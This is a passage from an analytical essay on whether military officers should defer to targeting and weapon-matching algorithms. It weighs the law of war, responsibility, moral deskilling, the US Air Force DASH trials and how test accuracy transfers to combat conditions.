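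People who agree on the evidence may still want different thresholds for a strike. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, model a weapon system in which the designers and the operator can value the possible outcomes differently. Suppose the designers consider a wrongful strike twice as bad as a missed target, and the operator considers it ten times as bad. The system will then recommend a strike when the probability that an object is a target exceeds 0.67, while the operator will require a probability above 0.91. If the probability is 0.8, the system recommends a strike and the operator refuses. The operator has not misread the evidence, but if the object turns out to be a target, an accuracy test will count the refusal as a mistake.

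### Where and when people use the system

The threshold rule works only if the probabilities are right, and an algorithm that estimates them well in one place may estimate them badly in another. A similar worry arose in the 1980s over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts that the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising the program in 1985, argued that programmers could not write the fire-control software without making assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys. The enemy could change those weapons and decoys on the day of battle, he said, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand.

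Suchman draws on this episode to distinguish verification from validity. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validity depends on whether the specification fits the world the system will operate in. Maven's developers ran into a version of this problem early on. They had trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but had to revise them because the trial area was different.

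*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reports that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. It gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in aerial photographs of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The problem also affects weapon matching, because a model without weather data may recommend an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud.

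Parnas had in mind a system that would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. An armed force that uses a targeting algorithm every day for months can find and correct some of the algorithm's faults, as programmers in Vietnam did when they fixed military software in the field. More testing can therefore reduce the uncertainty about conditions, but it can't settle what an attack is for, who is a legitimate target or how bad an error is, because these are choices.

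### Prediction and judgement

Economists describe that difference as one between prediction and judgement. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) draw the distinction in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, and Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) apply it to war in *Prediction and Judgment*. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay's summary for a general audience, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* in The National Interest, gives the example of an umbrella. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

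The weapon-target formula combines predictions (the kill probabilities) with judgements (the target values), and the threshold rule does the same with *p* and the two costs. A test of accuracy can show that an algorithm predicts better, but its recommendation also depends on judgements that the test takes as given.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war, because good data and clear judgement become more valuable as prediction becomes easier to produce. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorted military tasks by how good the data is and how clear the judgement is.

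| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| Difficult judgements | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The essay classifies targeting errors as cases of clear objectives and poor data, so it treats them mainly as failures of prediction. It treats defining the mission and setting the rules of engagement as matters of judgement. On this view, the objection about objectives applies more strongly to nominating targets than to identifying them.

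The scheme is an economic argument about which skills will matter, supported by military history. It does not compare the error rates of officers and algorithms, and the fact that a decision requires judgement does not show that any particular officer judges well.

Lindsay has since developed the argument about objectives. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* describes eight conditions that favour machine learning, such as plentiful examples, clear feedback and a problem that changes slowly, and argues that most are hard to meet in war. One condition is definable goals, but goals in war are "ambiguous, contested, and evolving". Lindsay accepts that military software works well on stable, well-defined problems, so the argument still allows deference to algorithms on some tasks.

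The article also calls judgement "a consummately human task". If this means that machines cannot produce target values or error costs, it is hard to defend, because a current language model will propose them when asked. Lindsay was less categorical in Georgia Tech's account of the 2022 study, asking when people would automate judgement and whether some parts of it were beyond automation. Brenner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that AI will improve strategic planning but that leaders cannot rely on it for judgement. Even if they could, a system that proposed a civilian cost of 4 would not establish why anyone should accept 4 instead of 1.

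### How well the objection holds up

The most direct answer is to add the missing objective to the model. When the analyst added a penalty for civilian harm to the two-weapon case, the model immediately produced the new best plan. An analyst can also add a constraint that forbids any attack on target 2. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept in their 2020 essay that a machine can apply human judgement in many cases if people can specify it precisely in advance. A commander who sets the penalty for a wrongful strike once, after careful thought, may do better than a tired officer who sets it anew in the middle of the night.

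Some critics object to the translation itself. *Probabilities towards death*, a study of two algorithms used by the US military, argues that this kind of calculation replaces practical moral judgement by turning the dilemmas of war into quantifiable problems. The objection has some merit, because a civilian cost of 4 means that the attacker would accept the harm in exchange for two-fifths of target 1's value, and an officer who sees only the final score may not realise that anyone made such a trade. But people who choose between the plans without a formula also make the trade, since their choice implies some limit on what the civilians are worth to them, even if they never put a number on it.

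People also have objectives they don't state. Lindsay studied a US special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province while serving in it, and found that its targeting process reinforced the task force's narrow view of the conflict. In Suchman's summary, the process favoured "direct action" and kept producing targets, at the expense of better-informed engagement with people on the ground. Suchman uses the study to challenge military claims of accuracy, but it is equally a problem for simply leaving the decision to people.

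The changed score in the two-weapon case does not prove that the crew was wise, either. Crew members who ignored the block of flats and each fired at the target that offered them the highest expected value would also choose "both on 1". An evaluator could test for this by giving the crew the same problem with and without civilians near target 2. If the crew makes the same choice both times, the civilians probably did not affect it.

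Others can also inspect a written objective. An auditor can see that the civilian cost is set to zero, ask why, and work out that any figure above 1.8 would change the plan. Nobody can inspect an officer's intuition as reliably, and officers may later give reasons that played no part in the decision.

Inspecting the objective works well for an optimiser with a short formula, but less well for a system that learns from examples, because much of what such a system treats as a target comes from its labels and training data. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that some learning systems are black boxes, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. Secrecy is another obstacle. According to Suchman, the Pentagon claimed that all 5,000 documents on Google's work for Maven were exempt from freedom of information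 law. In such cases only people with access can inspect the objective, and they may be the people who chose it.

### Goals that change, and goals in dispute

These answers assume that someone knows the objective and can write it down before the attack, so they work less well when it changes during an operation. Suppose target 2 is a bridge, and headquarters decides halfway through the campaign that its own troops will need to cross it. Once the value of destroying the bridge falls below 2.4, "both on 1" becomes the better plan, even with no civilians nearby. But the model will keep assigning weapon B to the bridge until someone updates that value.

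Changing a target's value takes seconds, but the person who hears about the new plan may not know that the number exists or may have no authority to change it. Goldfarb and Lindsay similarly point out that data may stop being relevant when the mission changes, and they think people are needed to notice this. An officer who refuses to bomb the bridge has new information, as in Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg, but this information is about the attacker's own aims. If the staff judge overrides by the old target values, they will record the refusal as an error and count it as evidence for taking away the officer's right to refuse.

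Sometimes nobody has agreed on the objective. Lindsay notes that a state may want more power, lower costs, more influence or less uncertainty, and cannot optimise for all of them at once. Its preferences among these goals come from outside the model, and allies, ministries and military commands may each have different ones.

Such disagreements do not always affect the recommendation. If one ally counts the civilian harm at target 2 as 0.5 and another as 1.5, both should prefer the original plan, because neither figure reaches the switching point of 1.8. They can then defer to the model without settling their argument. If the figures are 1 and 3, the allies need different plans, and a more accurate estimate of the kill probabilities will settle the choice only if it moves the switching point outside that range. Averaging their figures gives 2, which favours the second ally's plan, but giving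 the two figures equal weight is itself a political decision. A statistician could estimate how much the omitted harm would change the results, but the two governments would still have to agree on how much that harm matters. If they haven't agreed by the time the recommendation arrives, an officer who follows it is applying whatever number the analyst entered.

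## The case for human decision even where the algorithm scores higher

Some lawyers, soldiers and humanitarian organisations would leave certain decisions to people even if the algorithm made fewer mistakes than officers in tests where the force will use it. They would do so even if everyone agreed on the objective, the labels and how much each error matters. They appeal to the law of war, to responsibility and respect for those who may die, and to the effect of deference on officers' skill.

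### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three main duties on anyone who plans or orders an attack.

| Duty | What the attacker must do | What investigators could check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects | Often, who or what was there |
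| Precautions | Take all feasible steps to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm | Which steps were available, though "feasible" is partly a judgement |
| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | How good the estimates were, but not what counts as "excessive" |

To judge whether an attack is proportionate, a planner estimates how many civilians it will harm and what military advantage it will bring, then decides whether the harm is excessive. Software can improve the estimate of civilian harm, and investigators can sometimes check that estimate afterwards by counting the dead. They have no such check on whether the harm was excessive. If a strike on a command post will probably kill four civilians, no later discovery can show whether four was too many, because there is no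 agreed measure of how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies.

Lawyers therefore ask whether a reasonable commander, acting in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time, could have concluded that the harm would not be excessive. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation*, a chapter on how AI is changing the law, describes this standard as relatively subjective and says it leaves commanders a significant margin. Two commanders can decide the same case differently and both act lawfully.

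The margin has limits. Hardly anyone would think it proportionate to bring down an occupied block of flats to kill one sentry, and an evaluator could use such cases to catch a system that recommends plainly unlawful attacks. But in a contested case, where six of ten experienced commanders would approve a strike and four would refuse, an algorithm that approves it matches the majority but isn't necessarily right.

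Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, makes proportionality central to the case against deference. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she argues that growing reliance on quantitative tools risks displacing the contextual judgement that the rule requires. Taylor Woodcock had earlier concluded that decision support systems lacked the capacity for such judgements, according to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023). Progress in AI could undermine that claim, as it could Lindsay's description of judgement as a human task. It is less likely to undermine Dorsey's concern, because machines that make better assessments could displace human judgement even faster.

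The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have mandated to protect people in armed conflict, holds that humans must make the legal determinations. In comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC says commanders may consider a decision support system's output, but technical indicators can never replace a human judgement about whether a person or object is a lawful target. The law expects commanders to assess information from all available sources, so relying on one system's output alone is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation". The ICRC wants users to have the means to challenge an output, another source to check it against, and enough time to think.

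This rules out deference in decisions about who or what is a lawful target and how much civilian harm is excessive. It applies much less to assigning interceptors to missiles, a technical task that rarely requires a legal judgement.

Dorsey and Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, doubt that a human check does what armed forces say it does. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, point out that autonomous weapons have attracted far more scrutiny than decision support. They explained why they think this is a mistake in a submission to the UN Secretary-General with Ingvild Bode and Elke Schwarz, *Views of members of the scientific community and civil society* (Dorsey, Bo and colleagues, 2025). They argue that governments treat errors in these systems as tolerable because they assume a person will catch them, but that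 this control is often superficial. They write that the systems are too complex for a reviewer to examine properly, speed up the work, and can amplify habits such as anchoring on the first answer. The submission relies on legal and political research rather than measurements, and experiments on how people use advice would test its argument better.

The law allows good tools, however. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that decision support may reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use it well. Software could find civilians, recognise protective emblems such as the red cross, or help planners choose a less destructive weapon. Because attackers must take all feasible precautions, a commander who ignored a system that reliably spotted civilians might have to explain why.

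Independent checking could lead to more deaths if officers' overrides are usually wrong, and this is a harder objection. But the three duties are mostly reasons not to attack. An officer who only cancels strikes cannot add to the wrongful ones, though some of the real targets spared may go on to kill people. The law gives officers no special reason to attack a target the algorithm recommended against attacking.

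New international rules may not cover decision support. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The definition that government experts adopted in September covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This seems to exclude systems whose recommendations need a person's approval, although Aurel Sari thinks, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), that the wording could still cover parts of a network that can feed an autonomous weapon.

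### Who answers for the strike

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a car because a system recommended it based on phone records, video and past cases. The car turns out to hold a family. The officer could not reconstruct how the system reached its answer, the commander had told the staff to follow it, and the developers had never heard of the car. Each can blame someone else, a situation that lawyers and philosophers call a responsibility gap.

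Criminal law may not punish an officer who attacks civilians by mistake on an algorithm's recommendation. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an officer who honestly believed that the car held fighters did not intend to attack civilians. But an officer who misread the video without any software would also lack intent, so honest mistakes in war often go unpunished whether or not an algorithm is involved.

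The software changes the inquiry afterwards. Investigators can ask an analyst what they saw and why they thought it was a weapon, but they may learn much less from a system that merges several analyses into one output. Holland Michel warns that such merging can leave a person able only to approve or reject the finished plan. Contracts can make the inquiry harder still. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) lists licensing terms and the role of private companies among the obstacles to accountability.

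The ICRC insists that responsibility stays with individuals and their commanders and cannot pass to a machine, though it concedes that these systems may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), John Ringquist and David Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff College, make a similar point with a variant of the trolley problem. In the usual version, a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In theirs, a model chooses the track, and they hold both its designer and the person who handed over the choice responsible for what happens.

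Relying on a system is a decision that others can judge, which answers much of the worry about a responsibility gap. Using a well-tested system in the conditions of the test is much like trusting a good radar, but a commander who moves it to an unfamiliar city without further testing is at fault, even if the first strike happens to hit the right car. The officer on shift usually did not choose the system, and blaming that officer for an output nobody could check would mainly protect the people who chose it.

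However, the commander then answers for a policy and its error rate. The family's relatives may want to know why someone thought this particular car was a target, and "the system is wrong once in a hundred cases" doesn't explain that. Prosecutors and relatives can reasonably want a fuller explanation, but if providing one requires a less accurate procedure, the additional errors will kill other families.

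### Whether people have a right to a human decision

In August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that humanity was close to crossing a "moral red line" with the autonomous targeting of people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, partly because it finds them ethically unacceptable. It would permit some autonomous weapons that attack only military objects, within strict limits. In December the ICRC renewed its call for a ban in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

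The principle is that killing a person is grave enough to require a decision by someone who understands what death means. A system that assigns people to categories has no such understanding, however accurate it is. The principle protects fighters as well as civilians, so a lower error rate does not satisfy it. The law also permits soldiers to attack an enemy who is asleep or obviously terrified without requiring them to. A soldier may therefore spare that enemy, although an accuracy test would count this as a missed target.

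Civilians might prefer the algorithm. Suppose officers wrongly strike 20 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles they examine, and the algorithm wrongly strikes 10. Leaving the decision to the officers would then destroy ten more civilian vehicles per thousand. Most people driving through the area would presumably choose the algorithm because it is less likely to kill them, and it would be strange to override that choice out of respect for them. Human discretion isn't always merciful either, as the survey of American troops in Iraq showed.

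The principle also condemns much of ordinary warfare if it applies to every death, since an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider the soldiers there one by one. The principle is more plausible where the attacker singles someone out. Ranking individuals, as Lavender does, is much closer to passing judgement on a person than planning missile interceptions is.

With decision support, a person approves the strike, but approval alone may not be the decision that the principle requires. Ringquist and Thompson cite reports that recommendations in Gaza led to lethal decisions in twenty seconds or less. An officer who spends twenty seconds confirming an entry on a list has hardly considered the target's death, and the target would lose little if an algorithm replaced that officer. Anyone who defends human decision on grounds of respect therefore has to defend slower decisions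 too, whatever the military disadvantage.

### Whether deference wears down judgement

Ringquist and Thompson worry mainly about the effect on commanders. They argue that even if AI improves accuracy or reduces bias, officers who repeatedly defer to it can lose the ability to make moral judgements, which they call "moral deskilling".

The argument comes from Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. Practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well. On this account, it grows through experience and deliberation, and no set of rules can replace it. Habits of deference shape character too, so an officer who routinely accepts the quick, technically correct answer learns not to deliberate. Ringquist and Thompson don't want commanders to refuse AI, and say that someone who routinely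 ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

They offer no measurements of officers' judgement before and after using such systems. Their examples from Gaza and from the American war against Iran in 2026 concern speed, and they say that whether the leaders involved in Gaza lost any skill is beyond the article's scope. They mention a 2025 goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. At twenty seconds per decision, that would take at least six people working without pause. Such a pace leaves little room for deliberation, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgement has declined.

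Aristotle's account of how people acquire a virtue also leaves open how quickly an experienced officer would lose it. Reviewing recommendations may even be good practice. An officer who examines fifty proposed targets and learns what happened to them could gain more than one who prepares two from scratch. To find out, an armed force could have one group of staff officers work with recommendations for six months and a similar group work without them, then give both groups the same planning problems to solve without the system.

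If human skill does decline, comparisons between people and algorithms will become misleading, because the algorithm's lead will grow even if the algorithm doesn't improve. The force would also lose people who can set sensible target values or notice that its own troops now need a bridge on the target list.

Ringquist and Thompson recommend that officers learn staff work both with and without AI, partly because they may lose access to it in war. This is sensible, but officers can practice in exercises without risking wrongful strikes, so it doesn't justify keeping people in charge of live strikes where they make more mistakes. With the error rates above, letting officers decide on 100 civilian vehicles for practice would mean one additional wrongful strike on average.

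Exercises teach some skills better than others. An instructor can easily check whether a captain can estimate blast damage without software, but it is harder to check whether the captain would notice something important that nobody had written into the scenario. Noticing such things is much of what Ringquist and Thompson mean by practical wisdom.

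## Trials of algorithms and human crews at matching weapons to targets

How much an armed force loses by leaving decisions to people depends on how much better the algorithm performs. The most direct public comparison of algorithms and people at matching weapons to targets comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, a battle laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, hosted three in 2025. Participants were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

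The experiments follow an Air Force model that breaks command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, crews first decide whether an object should become a target, then which weapon system should attack it, then what else the attack needs, such as a route and supporting aircraft. DASH 1, 2 and 3 tested these decisions in that order, so only DASH 2 was specifically about matching weapons to targets.

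### The DASH 2 task

The Air Force calls the task "match effectors". The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) defines it as identifying and ranking the units, platforms or weapons that could achieve a particular effect, alone or in packages.

Ranking the weapons for each target separately differs from using the weapon-target formula, which assigns every weapon at once. Each ranking can be correct while the overall plan is poor. In the two-weapon case, A and B are equally good against target 2, so a crew that deals with target 2 first might use A there and leave B for target 1. That plan destroys an expected value of 9 instead of 11. To avoid this, the software or the crew has to keep track of where else each weapon is needed.

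Six teams from companies the Air Force has not named and one Air Force team built software for DASH 2. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the format. Battle managers first ran through a scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. The developers then had two weeks to write software, which they tested in similar scenarios with feedback from battle managers. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the Air Force used the final demonstrations to compare crews working alone with crews using the software.

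### Faster, with about as many errors

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, said the software took roughly eight seconds to generate ten courses of action, while the human crew took about 16 minutes to generate three. That is 400 times as many plans per second, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Claude said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

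The Department of War promises better accuracy in its headline, but reports in the text only that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, likewise told DefenseScoop that the error rates were commensurate (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Claude's remark is compatible with this, since crews make unworkable plans too. However, the case for deference requires the algorithm to make fewer errors than people, and on the official account it made about as many. DASH 2 therefore supports only a claim about speed. Speed is still valuable, because a crew that has a list of options within ten seconds can spend the next quarter of an hour checking them.

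The published speeds are hard to reconcile. Claude's timings imply that the software was 120 times faster, while Ohlund said it was 16 times faster. Claude's figures of ten plans and three plans amount to about a threefold increase, while the official figure is thirtyfold. A senior airman told DefenseScoop that the baseline process took about 10 minutes, not 16. The numbers may measure different things, such as the software's running time and the time a crew took to decide with its help. The Air Force has not published definitions.

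The number of options a tool produces also matters far less than the quality of the first few, because in practice people will look at the top of the list. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes for a single problem. Ohlund said that one company's recommendations were about 70 per cent valid and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. He did not say whether the highest-ranked options were valid more often than the rest.

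### An infrared weapon under cloud

Claude's example of an unworkable plan, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when clouds can hide the target from the sensor. Suppose an infrared missile has a kill probability of 0.8 in clear weather and 0.2 under cloud, and a radar-guided missile has 0.6 in both. Software without weather data will rank the infrared missile first even under cloud, when it is a third as likely to work as the radar-guided one.

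Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then the squadron's commander, told DefenseScoop that the software got some answers wrong because the Air Force had not given it weather variables, which a person would consider automatically. This is a military version of Meehl's broken leg case, and the officer should override the software. Breaking Defense adds that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

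It is also one of the easier faults to repair. Developers can add a weather feed and a rule about which sensors work in cloud. Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the lack of checks, and the same tool with weather data might have been more accurate than the crews. But somebody has to notice an omission before developers can repair it, and battle managers may not think to mention the next missing variable.

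DASH 3 did not settle whether the repair works. According to the Air Force's official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, staff introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. This tested whether a crew could change its plan, but did not test whether the software checks if clouds would block a missile's sensor. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but the infrared recommendation need not have involved one, because software can choose a real weapon, use accurate data about it and still recommend it in unsuitable weather.

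### The 97 and 48 per cent of DASH 3

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced a much larger gap. Seven teams again took part, this time with American, Canadian and British operators.

| | DASH 2: matching weapons | DASH 3: courses of action |
|---|---|---|
| Software's time | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Crews' time | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software's quality | "On par" with crews; one tool about 70% valid | Best tool: 97% viable and tactically valid |
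| Crews' quality | No figure published | Typically 48% viable and tactically valid |

The two columns can't be used to measure how much the software improved between July and September, because the tasks were different. Some DASH 3 problems did not involve an attack. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) mentions rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. The 97 per cent therefore measures performance in military planning in general, including weapon matching.

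It is also the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent is typical of human crews. The Air Force has published neither the other tools' scores nor the best crew's. Luck usually inflates the highest of several scores somewhat, but it can't explain a gap this wide. If all seven tools were no better than the crews, and judges marked 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 60 per cent on average.

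A buyer can reasonably compare the best tool with a typical crew, because an air force can install that tool in every operations centre but can't copy its best crew. The comparison is reasonable only if the tool repeats its score on problems that weren't used to choose it. The figures don't show that AI in general reached 97 per cent, or that a commander should trust whichever tool is available.

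### Whether the crews had a fair chance

The software and the crews received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets listing missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating particular targets. People often forgot or misremembered this material under pressure, but the best software did not.

The two sides had the same documents but were not equally prepared. Before timing began, the company behind the 97 per cent tool had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat this work, possibly in a hurry, whenever the forces or the orders changed. A clear table of weapons and their effects might also have helped the crews.

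The crews also faced problems outside their normal training. They had to plan across air, sea, space and cyberspace, using unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew from work. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put everyone under stress and gave them an hour for the problems. The software's developers had tailored it to this kind of exercise, although, as Breaking Defense points out, it too lacked years of use in a joint operations centre.

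These conditions make 48 per cent a poor estimate of what experienced planners achieve on familiar work, though it may be a better estimate for the first days of a large war, when crews are tired, overloaded and responsible for weapons they have rarely used. The Air Force could find out how much of the gap comes from the conditions by giving some crews the same problems with more time, a searchable briefing and specialists from the other services.

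### What counted as viable

The Air Force has not published who judged the DASH 3 plans, how many plans they judged, what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The call for DASH 2 lists speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as criteria, but the details of the experiment are in documents that the laboratory distributed with the call.

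The meaning of the result could depend on the missing criteria. Ohlund said the software took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. If the judges mainly checked fuel and timing against the briefing, software that calculates from the briefing's figures should rarely fail. It would be close to the optimiser that Olwell and Washburn describe as bound to win. Such software would still be useful, since a plan that needs more fuel than is available can't be carried out. If experienced officers instead judged whether each plan would work against an enemy who reacts, 97 per cent would be far more remarkable. It is also unclear whether the judges could fail a plan for endangering civilians.

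Even a fair test of viability checks only whether a plan can be carried out, not how much it would achieve. All four plans in the two-weapon case are viable in the sense that the weapons can reach the targets, but the expected value they destroy ranges from 4.5 to 11. Software that listed only the worst plan would score 100 per cent, while a crew that proposed the best plan and one impossible plan would score 50 per cent.

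The crews' score could also understate how often they had a viable plan to choose from. Suppose a crew proposes three plans for each problem, as in Claude's account of DASH 2, and each has a 48 per cent chance of being viable. If the failures are independent, the crew will have at least one viable plan for 86 per cent of the problems. The true share would be lower if a single mistake, such as misunderstanding a jammer's range, ruined all three plans. The crew would also have to recognise which plan was viable.

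First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Her description suggests that operators expected to improve the software's plans. It doesn't contradict the 97 per cent figure, because an incomplete plan can still be viable and Nguyen may have been using one of the weaker tools. The Air Force has not reported whether the operators' changes made the plans better or worse, which someone deciding on a policy of deference would need to know.

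The gap remains despite these caveats. If the criteria were fair, the crews' plans failed 52 times in 100 and the best tool's failed three times, a far larger difference than the average advantage of formulas in the research that followed Meehl. Better-trained crews might close some of the gap, but they would have to plan in less than a minute to match the software's speed. The software had little development time, and there are known ways to fix the faults found in it. On this reading, a commander facing a similar problem with properly prepared data would need a good reason to start from the crew's plan instead of the tool's.

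### The 2026 rounds

The Air Force has continued the series but has not published another comparison of this kind. In May 2026 it held MASH, a larger version that linked tools for all three of the 2025 decisions. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could complete five or six with the software. The team had also practiced for a week by then, which may account for some of the improvement.

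Operators served as "expert evaluators" at MASH, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software, but the evaluators knew whose work they were judging. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions, but he gave no error rates.

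Error rates matter more when tools feed into one another. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If software performed each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, only about 67 per cent of plans would contain no mistakes. Ohlund said that none of the companies' DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use.

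Another DASH took place in July 2026. The official call, reproduced in G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026), was about a different decision, how to position and supply forces. But an official photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. The Air Force measured each run as it happened but has not released figures comparing the accuracy of people and software.

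The rules of engagement changed partway through the July scenarios. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems in which operators must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but they are harder to score, because two judges could agree that a plan is feasible and still disagree about whether it risks too many aircraft for what it would achieve.

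## Whether accuracy in identifying targets carries over from tests to war

Before a crew can match a weapon to a target, somebody has to identify the target. An algorithm that identifies targets better than people in a test may be worse than people in war, because real targets may be rarer in war than in the test or may look different.

### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose an algorithm has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent, while a human analyst has a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The analyst misses more fighters but rarely mistakes anyone else for one. An evaluator first tests both on a group in which half the people are fighters. A military force then uses both in a town of 10,000 people, 200 of whom are fighters.

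| | Algorithm | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 90% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy in the town | 90% | 98.4% |
| Fighters found, of 200 | 180 | 140 |
| Others wrongly identified, of 9,800 | 980 | 98 |
| Precision in the town | 16% | 59% |

The algorithm is more accurate than the analyst on the test but less accurate in the town, even though their error rates are the same in both. This is because the town has far more people who aren't fighters, and the analyst is very good at recognising them. With these error rates, the algorithm is more accurate only where fighters make up more than about 31 per cent of the people examined. A force might reasonably prefer the algorithm for people leaving a known weapons depot and the analyst for a busy street.

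Overall accuracy is still a poor reason to choose the analyst. The numbers of people identified correctly and wrongly are more informative. The algorithm finds 40 more fighters than the analyst and wrongly identifies 882 more people as fighters, or about 22 for each extra fighter found.

Someone could raise the algorithm's threshold until its specificity matched the analyst's 99 per cent. How many fighters it would still find depends on how well its scores separate fighters from everyone else. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would find about 59 per cent of the fighters, still fewer than the analyst. Another algorithm with the same results at the original threshold might find 80 per cent at the higher one, and then it would be the better choice.

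The force could also use both the analyst and the algorithm. If the analyst independently reviews the 1,160 people the algorithm identified, about 126 fighters and 10 others will remain. Precision rises to 93 per cent, but 74 fighters escape. This calculation assumes that the analyst and the algorithm make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same phone records.

A small test may not reveal the problem. A balanced set of 600 people contains only 300 who are not fighters. Even if an algorithm misidentified none of them, its true error rate for non-fighters could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, it would mistake 98 people in the town for fighters.

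### The 2021 Air Force test

Sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in the example, but in practice they can fall sharply when conditions change. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described such a case in December 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recognition program had performed well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its answers came with 90 per cent confidence.

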